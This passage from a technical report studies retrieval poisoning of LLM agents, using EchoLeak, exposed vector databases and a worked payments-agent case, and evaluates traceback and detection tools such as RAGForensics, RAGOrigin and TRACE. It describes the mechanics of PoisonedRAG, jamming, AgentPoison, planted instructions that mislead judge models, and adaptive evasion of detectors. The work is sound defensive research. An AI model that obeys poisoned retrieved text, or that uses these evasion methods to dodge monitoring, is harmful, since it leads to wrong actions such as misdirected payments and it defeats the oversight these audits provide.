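Microsoft first told Korman that it assigns CVEs when customers have to take action, and then that the flaw was not "critical". The first reason doesn't fit EchoLeak, which received a CVE although customers had nothing to do. It also doesn't fit a later Copilot flaw, for which Microsoft stated in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* that customers need take no action. The second reason is consistent with EchoLeak, which Microsoft gave a critical severity score of 9.3 out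 of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

Customers needed to know that their older logs might be incomplete, even though they didn't have to install anything. Korman argues this persuasively for companies under health privacy law and for lawsuits in which audit logs are evidence. Better logging from August onwards doesn't restore missing records of which files Copilot read in June. Suppose a company suspects that an employee who left in June used Copilot to copy its customer list. If the log has no entry for the list, a lawyer who doesn't know about the gap may take that as proof that the employee never saw it.

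### References instead of text

When Copilot's logging works as intended, asking it to summarize a file creates a record that Copilot accessed the file on the user's behalf. Pistachio notes that this is a "CopilotInteraction" record, not the "FileAccessed" event logged when someone opens a file directly. An investigator who searches only for ordinary file events will miss everything people read through Copilot, even if the log is complete.

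The Copilot audit log omits the text of users' prompts. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons: prompts can contain confidential or personal information that administrators shouldn't be able to browse, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest them. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, also shows how investigators can use the surrounding sign-in data to learn, for example, whether the user passed a second identity check and whether the company managed the device. These details help establish who was asking, but not what Copilot retrieved.

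If the payments agent kept a log of this kind, it would list the files that contained B, C and A, but not the query or the passages that the model received. Like a bare chunk identifier, a file name does not show whether someone has edited the text since. It also does not show which part of the document the model received. If the true account number is on page 40 of a supplier contract and the search returned only page 3, the log will make it look as if the model had the right number.

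Splunk's reasons for leaving out prompts justify keeping them out of a log that many administrators can read, but not discarding them. A company can store the text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends.

### Vector databases open to the internet

An attacker can bypass the assistant if its vector store is open to the internet. Chroma, an open-source vector store, doesn't require a login unless the operator switches one on. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma servers reachable over the internet. It requested a list of collections from each server and then their contents, and 406 servers (35%) returned data.

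The number of servers without a login may be higher than 406. The other 764 either refused access or were empty, and some of the empty ones may also have been open to anyone. Most of the 406 seemed to be simple experiments with little unique data, so the figure is not a count of serious leaks. Some were in real use, though, including stores for chatbots about hotels and flats and one that held customer support conversations. About a third of the databases had five or more collections, and the largest had 4,315.

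The most notable leak in UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) came from My Jedai, a small Russian company whose customers build their own chatbots. The company had left open a database with 341 collections. One collection held survey answers from people who make designs for the Australian company Canva, including 571 different email addresses and comments about pay and working conditions. Others contained support chats with links to file servers and development systems. UpGuard notified My Jedai on 1 May 2025, and the company had secured the database by the next day.

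This personal data was actually exposed, whereas in EchoLeak researchers staged the theft. UpGuard doesn't report how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had copied it. Finding out whether anyone had would require the database server's own access log, because the chatbots' retrieval records don't cover direct reads of the database.

An earlier scan by Naphtali Deutsch of Legit Security found dozens of vector databases exposing highly sensitive information, according to Dark Reading's *Hundreds of LLM Servers Expose Corporate, Health & Other Online Data*. Deutsch's scan and UpGuard's don't establish a trend, because UpGuard looked only at Chroma and Deutsch also looked at other kinds of AI software. Both are snapshots of servers that anyone on the internet could reach, so they can't measure how many companies give too many of their own staff access to a private database.

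Anonymous users may be able to write to an open store as well as read it. In a demonstration, UpGuard added misleading documents, removed correct ones, and replaced others with text that sent readers to an attacker's site. In the payments case, someone with write access could insert B and C and delete A without sending an email or tricking the ingestion software. The record of the payment would then show two texts under the right tenant and nothing wrong with the search. An auditor could still catch the change by comparing the store with the company's ingestion records, which would have no entry for B or C.

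### OWASP's 7,714 incidents

The largest published count of incidents comes from OWASP, which compared practitioners' opinions with incident records for its 2026 list of risks. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and classification software could sort 6,639 of them. The remaining 1,075, about one in seven, had too little detail to classify. OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incidents one-quarter.

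Practitioners ranked prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and says that low counts mean the defences are working.

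Several things have to happen before a retrieval attack becomes a public incident:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone detects and traces × share that becomes public

Good defences lower the second term. Poor records lower the third, and the count falls in the same way. In this invented comparison, two industries each face 10,000 attempts:

| | Strong defences, good records | Weak defences, poor records |
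|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 1%, or 100 | 25%, or 2,500 |
| Successes that someone detects and traces | 50%, or 50 | 2%, or 50 |
| Traced attacks that become public | 10%, or 5 | 10%, or 5 |

Both industries have five incidents in the public record, although one has suffered 25 times as many successful attacks as the other. The low count for prompt injection is therefore consistent with OWASP's explanation but is not evidence for it.

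EchoLeak gives the explanation some support, because Microsoft had several defences in place and closed the flaw before any known attack, though a single email got past all of them. The incidents in OWASP's corpus also suggest that detection matters. Misinformation ranked near the top on incidents and near the bottom in the vote. A user can see a wrong answer on the screen, but finding a poisoned text behind it requires a record of what the system retrieved. Some incidents classed as misinformation may therefore be retrieval attacks that nobody traced. Without a retrieval record, the payments company could have reported only that its agent used a wrong account number.

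Classification also hides retrieval attacks, because many of them belong under headings other than vector and embedding weaknesses. Ravia assigns EchoLeak to three OWASP categories, none of them the vector category, and considers prompt injection the best fit. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) mentioned thousands of real-world incidents when it announced the list, but gave no figure for any single risk.

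Vulnerability databases also record flaws rather than attacks. EchoLeak has one CVE, and would still have one if criminals had used it on a thousand mailboxes. The gap in Copilot's audit log has no CVE, so a count of CVEs would miss it, even though the gap could have hidden other incidents.

A company can estimate its own detection rate by placing harmless marked texts where its agents will retrieve them, without telling the staff who monitor the logs, and counting how many the staff find. If they find 10 of 50, the rate is about 20%, and a year in which they traced 10 real attacks probably included about 50 attacks. The true number may be higher, because an attacker will usually try harder to stay hidden than a colleague running a test.

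## Detecting, tracing and removing poisoned texts

Most attacks leave traces in a complete retrieval record, but someone has to distinguish them from the traces of ordinary searches. A monitoring program can look for them before anyone reports a problem. Once a wrong answer is discovered, an investigator can work back from it to the stored texts that caused it, which researchers call traceback. The company then has to remove those texts and find out what else they affected.

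### Warning signs in retrieval records

In the payments case, a search for the supplier's bank details presumably ranked A first until B and C arrived. A program could compare each day's results with earlier ones and flag any recently added text that outranks a long-standing one. It would need each chunk's rank, hash and ingestion date. It would also flag honest updates, because when a supplier really does change banks, its new letter should outrank the old one. An alert therefore doesn't prove that a text is poisoned, but it is a reason to check who supplied it.

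Some poisoned texts rank high for many different queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a tool that counts how many queries return each document and flags counts far above what chance would produce. A simple way to measure how unusual a count is would be a z-score. If a document appears in h results, and the average and standard deviation across all documents are μ and σ, the z-score is

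z = (h − μ) / σ

With an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, a document that appears 85 times scores 20. An attacker can keep the overall count low by targeting a single subject, so the tool also calculates the share of each subject's queries that return a document, and flags the document if its share in one subject is far above its share in the others. The tool would probably still miss B and C, because they match questions about one supplier and would appear in few searches.

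Clusters of similar texts are a better sign of B and C. The PoisonedRAG attack plants five texts per question, all supporting the same false answer. Their hashes differ because a model words each text differently, so a program has to compare their embeddings or claims.

Queries can also look unusual, such as the bursts of near-identical questions an attacker sends while refining a jamming document. To look for AgentPoison, a program could find memory entries that searches rarely return and check whether the few queries that returned each entry share an odd phrase.

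### Detection and false alarm rates

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector called TRACE, which looks for a claim repeated across the retrieved texts. For each text, TRACE calculates which words most affect the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same influential phrase appears in enough of the five retrieved texts, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as the answer. It raises an alarm if influential words recur in this second calculation too. The calculation needs the model's weights, which providers of most commercial models don't share.

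Tests of TRACE against PoisonedRAG covered six small open-weight models and three question sets. TRACE detected more than 90% of attacks in nearly all tests at its most sensitive setting, and its false alarm rate fell below 10% at its strictest setting. A company cannot get both results at once because they require different settings. At a setting in between, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean searches.

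A 13% false alarm rate is high for a system in daily use. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 searches a day and 10 of them return poisoned texts:

true alarms = 0.88 × 10 ≈ 9

false alarms = 0.13 × 9,990 ≈ 1,300

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. TRACE may still be useful for ranking searches that look suspicious for other reasons.

False alarms are more common when genuine texts agree. Chen and colleagues collected 17 searches in which at least three clean passages supported the right answer and ran them through three models. TRACE raised an alarm in 20 of the 51 checks, or 39%. Such false alarms would be a problem for the payments company, because a supplier's true account number appears on every one of its invoices. Because TRACE relies on repetition, it would probably miss a lone poisoned text, such as the one in Korn's experiment that called other sources outdated.

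Detectors that look for odd wording are less dependable. One common method measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) flagged texts whose perplexity exceeded the highest value among 1,000 clean texts. On Natural Questions, this method missed essentially all the poisoned texts from each of the nine attacks they tried. On HotpotQA, it caught nearly all the texts from three of the attacks but missed at least 74% of those from five others.

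They also tested attackers who adapt. RobustRAG, a defence they converted into a detector, has the model answer from each text separately and flags texts whose answers share words with the reported wrong answer. On Natural Questions, it missed 4% of jamming texts, rising to 49% when the attacker added a relevant genuine passage to each one and 64% when the attacker added a string of characters optimised against a different detector.

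### RAGForensics: a model judges the candidates

Traceback is easier than monitoring because the investigator already knows which answer was wrong. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present as the first traceback system for RAG, starts from a user's question q and the wrong answer t that the user reported. The aim is to find a set of texts whose removal stops the system from giving t. RAGForensics works in rounds:

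1. It retrieves the top K texts for q from the current collection, leaving out any it has already flagged.
2. It gives a judge model the question, the wrong answer and one retrieved text. The judge has to decide whether the text tries to induce that answer, ignoring its own knowledge and whether the answer is true.
3. It flags the text if the judge decides yes, and counts it as clean otherwise.
4. It repeats these steps until it has found K clean texts.

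In the payments case, K is 3. The first round retrieves B, C and A, and the judge should flag B and C. The second round retrieves A and the next two texts in the ranking. If both are clean, RAGForensics has three clean texts and stops. The same search then returns only texts that the judge has cleared.

The experiments used Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with five poisoned texts per question, K = 5 and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The attacks were the two versions of PoisonedRAG, with and without access to the retriever, and a third that replaced the false passage with an instruction. Each combination of attack and question set had 50 wrong answers. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones.

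For comparison, the model was asked to explain which texts it had used for its answer. Its explanations left out 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts, so a model's account of its own sources is a poor substitute for a record.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two ways for an attacker to fool the judge. The attacker could add a sentence claiming that the text will lead the model to the correct answer, or put the correct answer inside the poisoned text. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7% of poisoned texts and flagged no more than 4.3% of clean ones.

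The choice of judge matters more than these tests suggest. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt RAGForensics with small open-weight models as judges, it detected between 85% and 99% of attacks, depending on the model and question set. It took 5 to 17 seconds per question, compared with 1 to 9 seconds for TRACE.

Because of the judge's task, a flag also cannot distinguish an attack from an outdated file. An honest letter that lists an account since closed would lead the agent to the same wrong payment as a forged one, and the judge should flag both. An investigator still needs the text's provenance to tell them apart.

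### RAGOrigin: scoring responsibility

Most of the same researchers then built RAGOrigin, presented in *Who Taught the Lie?*. It works in three stages and replaces the judge's yes-or-no answer with a numerical score.

The first stage narrows the candidates. RAGOrigin ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of K. It has the model answer the question from each group in turn, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the reported error. The search stops once only half of the tested groups have reproduced the error. In the payments case, the first group, B, C and A, should give the false account, and the next group, E, F and G, should not. Half of the tested groups have then reproduced the error, so RAGOrigin stops with six candidates.

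The second stage gives each candidate text u three scores:

ES(u) = similarity between the embeddings of q and u

SC(u) = average log-probability of the words of q, given u

GC(u) = average log-probability of the words of the wrong answer, given u and q

A log-probability is closer to zero when the words are more likely. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B by default, calculates SC and GC, so the method works even if the provider of the main model reveals no probabilities. ES and SC both measure how well a text fits the question, while GC measures how strongly it points to the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the three on a common scale by subtracting each score's average among the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation. It then averages them:

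RS(u) = (ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)) / 3

where the marks show rescaled scores. These invented scores show how it might work for the payment:

| Text | ES′ | SC′ | GC′ | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, false account | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| C, false account | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| A, true account | 0.41 | 0.66 | −1.04 | 0.01 |
| E, other text | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
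| F, other text | −0.93 | −0.96 | −0.58 | −0.82 |
| G, other text | −1.37 | −1.33 | −0.63 | −1.11 |

A fits the question well but makes the false account number very unlikely, so its total is close to zero. Finally, RAGOrigin uses K-means clustering to divide the texts into two groups of similar scores and flags the group with the higher average, here B and C. Nobody has to set a threshold or know how many poisoned texts there are.

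The main experiments covered nine attacks on five question sets, with collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and 100 wrong answers for each combination. Five of the attacks try to make the system give a specific false answer. The other four (Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison) were set up to make it refuse to answer. The error rates in the table are for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the success rates cover all five sets.

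| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| False-answer attacks: poisoned texts missed | 0–1% | 0% |
| False-answer attacks: clean texts flagged | 2–6% | 0–3% |
| False-answer attacks: success after removing flagged texts | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Refusal attacks: poisoned texts missed | 54–87% | 0% |
| Refusal attacks: clean texts flagged | 0–4% | 0–3% |
| Refusal attacks: success after removing flagged texts | 55–97% | 0% |

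Zhang and colleagues attribute RAGForensics' failures to instructions in the poisoned texts that mislead the model judging them. RAGForensics' own tests with adapted attacks therefore understated the risk. RAGOrigin is harder to mislead this way because it measures probabilities and does not rely on a model's verdict.

The percentage of clean texts flagged is calculated over the narrowed set, which typically contains a few dozen texts. A rate of 3% therefore means at most about one wrongly flagged text per incident, even in a collection of millions. Tracing took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 per incident, so a company could afford to trace every complaint.

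The narrowing stage is essential. When RAGOrigin scored only the top five texts, it missed 45% to 48% of the PoisonedRAG texts and 80% of the Phantom texts. This is probably because all five were often poisoned, but K-means still split them into two groups and RAGOrigin treated one as clean. An auditor who runs the clustering only on the chunks listed in a retrieval record could make the same mistake.

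RAGOrigin was tested against attackers who add a genuine passage to each poisoned text, add a poisoned passage aimed at another question, or add characters optimised to lower SC and GC. On Natural Questions, it missed none of the poisoned texts and flagged at most 4% of clean ones. When the attack used pairs of texts that mislead the model only together, it missed at most 2%. These results are strong, but the people who designed the method also designed the attacks, and an attacker with more time might find a better one.

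K-means always produces two groups, so RAGOrigin will flag something even if no text is to blame. The researchers suggest first asking the model the question without any retrieved texts. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from training. This check recognised 97% of errors that occurred without any poisoning. But it doesn't protect against a false complaint. If an attacker reports the true account number as an error, RAGOrigin will flag A when it looks for texts that support that number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person review the result before anyone deletes a text.

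### When the collection has changed

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin need only the question and the wrong answer from the original run, so a company that kept poor records can still use these methods. For an agent, however, the question has to be the query that the model wrote. If the investigator has only the user's words, "Settle this invoice", both methods may fail to reach B. Small differences in wording matter less, since RAGOrigin did almost as well when users had paraphrased the attacker's question.

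Both methods search the collection as it is now. RAGOrigin's results hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant texts per question after the error, or when an attacker removed every text with the correct answer. The attacker in the payments case would probably delete or edit B and C, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. RAGForensics would then find no text that supports the false account. RAGOrigin might also find nothing, or might flag an unpoisoned text. To use either method, the company would have to rebuild the collection as it was on 12 November, from a snapshot of index version 1182 or the versioned text store.

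An investigator who has the saved input can avoid this problem. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, present RAGCharacter, which searches only the texts that the model received. During normal operation, the system saves the list of retrieved chunks, the complete prompt, the answer, and the position of each chunk within the prompt. After a report of a wrong answer, RAGCharacter hides parts of the saved prompt and runs the model again:

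1. It hides the wrong answer's words where they appear in the highest-ranked chunk that contains them. If the error disappears, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it hides up to five whole chunks, one at a time, and picks the one whose removal weakens the error most.
3. Within that chunk it tests up to five sentences, then up to twelve shorter phrases.
4. It repeatedly shortens the best phrase, to no fewer than four characters.
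5. If the error persists, it keeps the text hidden and starts again, for up to three rounds.

The last step helps with duplicates such as B and C, because a second round can hide C's copy of the false account number. If there were five planted copies, the three rounds might not hide them all.

Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models. They compared the characters that RAGCharacter marked with those the attacker had planted, dividing the number of characters in both sets by the number in either. The average score was 0.84 to 0.97 on Natural Questions and 0.67 to 0.94 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. Versions of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin that they adapted to mark passages within chunks scored between 0.19 and 0.81. Marking the exact words is useful if the attacker changed only the account number in a genuine letter, because the company can then correct the number and keep the rest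 of the letter.

These scores cover only cases in which the model repeated a planted answer. On MS MARCO, the four small open-weight models gave answers that matched no planted text 27% to 48% of the time. GPT-5-mini declined to answer in at least 88% of cases on each question set, which left few errors to trace. RAGCharacter cannot find a poisoned text that the search didn't return that day. An investigator could use RAGCharacter to identify the false claim, then use RAGOrigin to look for other texts in the collection that make the same claim.

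The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) groups traceback methods by whether they trace an output to parts of the model's input, whole documents, or a dataset whose owner suspects unauthorised use. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin trace outputs to documents, and RAGCharacter traces them to parts of the input. None of the three follows a false claim through an agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues leave even multi-turn conversations to future work.

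For memories, researchers mostly record in advance which entries came from which sources. Ding and colleagues describe MemLineage, a system by Ouyang and Hou that keeps these connections in a graph and blocks actions based on entries that descend from untrusted outside material. In the payments case, the graph would connect the agent's note to B and C, and the block could have prevented the second payment. But if the software that condenses memories drops the connections, the graph ends at that step.

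### Finding the other affected runs

Once the investigator has identified B and C, the next task is to find everything else they affected. A retrieval record lists the chunks that a run used. To look up the runs that used a chunk, the company needs an index in the opposite direction:

chunk hash → run, step, whether the chunk reached the model

Without the index, someone has to scan every record made since the attacker added B. The index is small enough to keep. A system that runs a million searches a day and retrieves ten chunks per search adds 10 million entries daily. At 48 bytes each, enough for a hash and the run and step numbers, they take up about 0.5 GB.

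The index should use hashes as well as identifiers, because the same text may be in the collection twice under different identifiers. It should also include chunks that a search returned but the harness left out of the model's input. Those chunks can't have affected the output directly, but they may have taken the place of a genuine text.

The search then has to follow anything that the affected runs wrote:

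1. Start with the hashes of B and C.
2. Find every run in which the model received one of them.
3. List what those runs produced, including payments, answers, notes, summaries and cached answers.
4. Add the hashes of any notes, summaries and cached answers to the starting list, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

An invented search might go as follows, with no run counted twice:

| Text looked up | Runs or questions exposed | Payments to the false account | New texts to look up |
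|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 12 | 3 | One note, one cached answer |
| The note | 5 | 2 | One summary |
| The cached answer | 4 | 0 | None |
| The summary | 2 | 1 | None |

If the company had looked up only B and C, it would have found three of the six payments, because the other three came from runs that retrieved neither text. Ding and colleagues describe the same principle for agents with lasting memory. Each action should link to the stored entries that justified it, so that when an entry proves bad, the company has a limited list of decisions to check.

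Some exposed runs will have given correct answers anyway, for example if the agent was only looking up the supplier's postal address. If agents often write notes, the list of exposed runs can grow until it includes most of their recent work. The company should therefore start with outputs that contain the false account number. If it saved the inputs, it can then rerun doubtful cases without the poisoned texts.

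The index can't find runs that the system didn't record. If the harness logs only a sample of searches, the company has to treat the result as a minimum and check the bank's records for other payments to the same account.

### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting a document from a shared drive removes only the original. By then the retrieval system has made its own copies, and other software may have made more from those. These are the main places to check:

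| Copy | Why it survives | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks and embeddings | Ingestion stored them separately from the document | The document's identifier in the vector store |
| Deleted embeddings in the index file | The store may hide them without erasing them | Inspect or rebuild the index file |
| Cached answers | The cache doesn't check whether the source still exists | The run that produced each answer |
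| Summaries | A model wrote them as new texts with their own hashes | The list of texts that went into each summary |
| Agent memories | The harness saved them as the agent's own notes | The record of each memory's creation |
| Learned procedures | An agent turned a past run into a reusable set of steps | The run the procedure came from |

A text search for the false account number will find only some of these copies. It will miss a note that reads "use this supplier's new bank, not the old one", which repeats the false claim without the number.

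A survey by Ding and colleagues found that research on agent memory often treats forgetting as a change to what a search returns. Some systems lower the ranking of old entries, but the right query can still retrieve them. In others, a user can delete a memory, but the summaries made from it remain. The survey cites work by Shah and colleagues in which supposedly forgotten information came back when someone asked for it indirectly or under another name.

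In a more thorough remedy, which Ding and colleagues credit to Zhao and colleagues, the system first withdraws everything that came from the bad source. It then restores an item only after checking it and confirming that all its sources are valid. Suppose an agent wrote a summary of the supplier's details from A, B and C. The system would withdraw the summary at once, so no agent could use it during the repair, and then have a model write a new one from A alone. In the tests that the survey cites, this method cut the use of invalid memories to nearly zero. The method requires a complete record of the texts used to produce each item, and summaries often lack one.

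The investigators need copies of B and C, the index and the records of affected runs before anyone removes them. Otherwise the company may destroy the only evidence of what the attacker wrote.

### How rarely researchers study audit and rollback

Cleaning the collection and the memories doesn't undo the payments. Ding and colleagues use "rollback" for reversing the effects of a stored item that turns out to be wrong, and they found little research on it. They labelled each of the 435 works in their survey with every stage of memory it deals with.

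| Stage | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rollback | 27 | 6% |

None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after memory had been corrupted, or what resources it took. The true shares for auditing, forgetting and rollback are probably even lower, because most of the searches looked for work on such subjects. The labels involve some judgement, but when a second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, agreement on stages was 0.82. Interest is growing, as no works from before 2025 covered rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. The counts cover only published research, and companies may have recovery procedures they haven't written about.

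The 27 works also cover tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Some restore an earlier version of a memory, which is fairly easy if the system kept one. Others undo the completed steps of a half-finished task. Reversing an effect outside the system is the hardest and, according to Ding and colleagues, the rarest. The payments company can delete the agent's note in seconds, but it can recover the money only if the bank or the recipient returns it.

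Rollback can itself cause harm. The survey describes work by Zheng and colleagues on agents that resume from an earlier saved state. The agent may word its requests slightly differently the second time, so an outside service treats them as new. Suppose the payments agent paid the false account and then correctly paid two other suppliers. If the company restores the agent to its state before all three payments and lets it continue, the agent may pay those two suppliers again. To prevent this, the harness has to save the result of every irreversible action and, during recovery, give the agent the saved result instead of repeating the action.

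## Measuring which retrieved text influenced an output

The payment record shows that the model received B, C and A, but the model may have ignored some of them. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that output that agrees with a document may come entirely from what the model learned in training, and that the output looks the same either way.

A model's reliance on its input also depends on its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model told to answer only from the retrieved passages declined to answer in all 147 runs when it was given three true but irrelevant passages. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered about 84% of the questions correctly. An auditor who reruns a model has to keep the original instructions, or the test may measure a different behaviour.

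### Influence as a comparison

Let v(S) be the probability that the model produces the output under investigation when its input contains the set S of retrieved texts and everything else stays the same. If N is the full set that the model received, the influence of a group of texts G is

influence of G = v(N) − v(N without G)

The definition uses probabilities because a model can respond differently to the same input. In the payments case, suppose the agent pays the false account with probability 0.9 whenever B or C is present, and never otherwise. Removing both lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0, so their joint influence is 0.9. A text can also have negative influence, as A would if the true account sometimes stopped the agent from paying the false one.

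Removing B from the saved input shows how the model used B. To find out what would have happened if nobody had planted B, the auditor has to remove it from the collection and search again, because another text would take its place in the top three. The methods for measuring influence mostly work on the saved input.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removes each text in turn and measures the drop:

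LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

For n texts, this takes n + 1 model calls if the model's probabilities are available. In the payments case, B and C both score 0 because either one alone keeps the probability at 0.9. A also scores 0, so the test detects no influence from any of the three texts.

Another method gives the model one text at a time and uses v({i}) as the score. B and C each score 0.9 and A scores 0, which is correct here. But this method fails when the output depends on several texts together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one text stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both texts to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

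Shapley values, which come from game theory, cover both situations. They add the texts to the input one by one, in every possible order, and average the gain in probability that each text brings:

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every set R of the other texts, and |R| is the number of texts in R. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the texts in R come before i. For the payment, there are six orders:

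| Order in which the texts are added | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The three values add up to 0.9, the difference between having all the texts and having none. They don't show whether B and C were each enough alone or worked only as a pair. If the agent paid the false account only when both were present, their Shapley values would still be 0.45:

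| | Leave-one-out score of B | Score of B alone | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either B or C is enough | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The error needs both | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

The company needs to know which case applies, because deleting B would prevent the error only if both texts are needed to cause it. With three texts, the auditor can test all eight subsets and report the results directly.

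Duplicates also lower each text's Shapley value. If m poisoned texts are each enough to cause the payment, each one's value is 0.9/m, so five copies score 0.18 each and twenty score 0.045 each. An attacker can therefore push every copy below a fixed threshold by planting more of them, without weakening the attack. To avoid this, the auditor should group texts that make the same claim and remove each group as a whole.

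Duplicates are common even without an attacker. Cho and Lee (2026) note in *RARE* that financial reports, legal codes and patents contain much repeated information. A supplier's true account number may appear on ten invoices, which would share the credit for a correct payment.

Computing exact Shapley values for n retrieved texts requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets, which is 8 for three texts but about 10¹⁵ for fifty. In practice, researchers randomly sample some of the orders in which the texts can be added, which takes roughly n model calls per order.

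### ContextCite and TracLLM

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, estimates each text's score from a limited number of random removals. It keeps or drops every text with equal probability, records how likely the original output is on the shortened input, and repeats this many times. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log( v / (1 − v) ) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

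Here xᵢ is 1 if text i was present and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the text's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This works because an output usually depends on only a few texts, and it keeps the number of calls low. In one example, 32 removals were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32 to 256 removals on two small models, using two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the output fell. ContextCite generally matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients or similarity. When they planted hostile instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked them first more than 95% of the time.

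The formula adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent "B or C". Suppose the probability of a false payment without B and C is 0.01 instead of 0, to keep the logarithm finite. A plain least-squares fit to all eight subsets ranks the texts correctly, giving B and C weights of 3.4 each and A a weight of 0. But the fitted formula predicts that removing B alone would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.62, while the actual probability would stay at 0.9. A company that trusted the prediction might overestimate how much deleting B would help.

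TracLLM reduces the computation needed to estimate Shapley values for long inputs. It divides the texts into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits those in half, repeating until each group contains one text. With 200 texts and K = 5, TracLLM scores about 60 groups over six rounds, while ordinary Shapley sampling scores all 200 texts separately. TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth of the gains from adding each group in different orders, because a text often adds nothing when it is added before another text it depends on. Finally, it takes the highest of the Shapley, leave-one-out and single-text scores.

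Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds every responsible text in two idealised cases. In the first, any one of those texts is enough to produce the output, as in the payments case. In the second, the output needs all of them. The proof requires K to be at least the number of responsible texts. If an attacker has planted more than K texts, an investigator can remove the ones TracLLM finds and run it again, repeating this until the output changes. In a test with ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 runs on average.

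### Attention and gradients

As a model writes each token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it draws from each. Averaging the weights on a retrieved text's tokens gives a score for that text with a single model call. A gradient score measures how much a tiny change in the numbers representing a text would change the probability of the output. Both scores require access to the model's internals.

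Attention also has a problem with duplicates, because each set of weights adds up to 1 and texts that make the same claim have to share it. If m tokens look identical to the model, each can receive at most 1/m. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the highest weight on a poisoned text falls as the number of poisoned texts rises.

Their method, also called AttnTrace, therefore takes random samples of the texts and averages the results:

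score(t) = (1/M) Σ xₘ(t) × aₘ(t)

The sum runs over M samples. xₘ(t) is 1 if sample m contains text t and 0 otherwise, and aₘ(t) is the average of the five highest attention weights on the text's tokens. The default is 30 samples, each containing 40% of the texts. If the model received 50 texts, a sample containing B would leave out C about 61% of the time, so B would often get the attention that it otherwise shares with C.

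### How accurate the methods are

TracLLM and AttnTrace were tested on the same PoisonedRAG attack, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. A search returned 50 texts for each question, normally including five poisoned ones, each generally enough on its own to cause the false answer. Every method had to name five texts. The call counts below follow from each method's settings, and the times are for Natural Questions.

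| Method | Model calls | Poisoned texts found, Natural Questions | Poisoned texts found, HotpotQA | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51 | 24% | 27% | 33 |
| Each text alone | 50 | 87% | 77% | 2 |
| Shapley values, 10 orders | About 500 | 82% | 75% | 152 |
| ContextCite | 500 | 83% | 74% | 180 |
| TracLLM | About 800, many on shorter inputs | 89% | 80% | 144 |
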